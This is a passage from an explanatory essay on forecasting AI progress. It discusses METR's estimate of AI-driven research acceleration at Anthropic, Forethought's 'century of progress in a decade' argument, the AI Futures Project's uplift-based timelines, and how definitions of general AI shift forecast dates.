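METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The Spanish-language news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, but warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

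### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's forecasts measure technological progress in years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will more likely than not produce as much progress within a decade as a century would bring at the recent rate. If history had moved ten times faster, the first atomic bomb would have been dropped on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began.

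The argument starts from research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Human effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The hardware AI companies use to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running models of a given ability about tenfold, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI matches the total human effort, most of the growth in research effort would come from AI. Forethought estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in total effort, but raises this to 10,000-fold as a cautious allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

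This unit works best for a machine that can replace a researcher completely. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which Forethought estimates would in some ways have taken people millions of researcher-years, but it can't do the rest of a researcher's job. A machine with uneven abilities can replace a huge number of people at one task and none at another, so we can't add up these numbers to predict how fast the whole project will go.

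"A century of progress" is also an average over fields. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, and says the century of progress could happen even with none in medicine. If half of all fields advanced by 200 years and the other half, including medicine, stood still, the average would still be 100 years.

### From yardsticks to dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed method for turning such measures into dates. The method begins with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition depends on which of the two the company would give up, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence, and the AI can have weaknesses that don't matter to the company.

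The forecasters then have to link the milestone to something they can extrapolate. They originally picked the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimated when models would reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work 5 times as fast after 18 months and 9 times as fast after 24. Whether the milestone requires an uplift of 5 or 9 would therefore change the forecast date by only six months.

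METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts sharply. If AI caused 80 percent of an extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that much acceleration by November 2026 a chance of less than 4 percent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several methods of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

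- Extending the recent rise in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model many times, and keeping only the runs that match an acceleration of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several of the methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so an error in it would affect all of them. The earliest date comes from the few runs of a model that had given the present situation a very low probability, and the group hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. METR's newer results also suggest that judgement is one of the things models are worst at, and research taste is a form of judgement.

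The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In one variant, the forecasters assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. The extra speed would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 by November 2026. Progress will be 2.7 times as fast by November 2027 if the extra speed keeps growing by 0.5 every six months, but 9.6 times as fast if it keeps multiplying by 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a naive extrapolation that assumes compounding growth and leads to superintelligence within a year.

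### What counts as general

Forecasts can also differ because forecasters are predicting different events, as Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which the site defines by a short list of tests, and October 2032 for the more demanding "first general AI system". In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts using a still more demanding definition, which requires general AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected that in 2050.

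The 2050 date is conditional on such a system arriving before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80 percent. Halving that gives roughly a 40 percent chance that it arrives by 2050.

The word "every" can account for a large part of these differences, because adding a requirement to a definition can make the date later but never earlier. If machines overtake 90th-percentile professionals in a twentieth of all occupations each year, starting in 2028, they will have done so in half of all occupations by the end of 2037 and in all of them by the end of 2047. Two people who agree about this future could still give dates for "general AI" ten years apart, because one means most occupations and the other means all of them.

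| Milestone | What the system has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures) | Be worth more to an AI company than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures) | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| General AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

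Definitions explain only part of the gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, although "virtually all" leaves room for a few exceptions. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give it about an even chance of arriving some 22 years before the surveyed experts' median date. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they made their forecast after seeing METR's report on Anthropic, published about six months after the survey. But even in August, before that report, their most bullish member had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Mowshowitz, who had also read the report, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is less likely than not to arrive in 2027, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.
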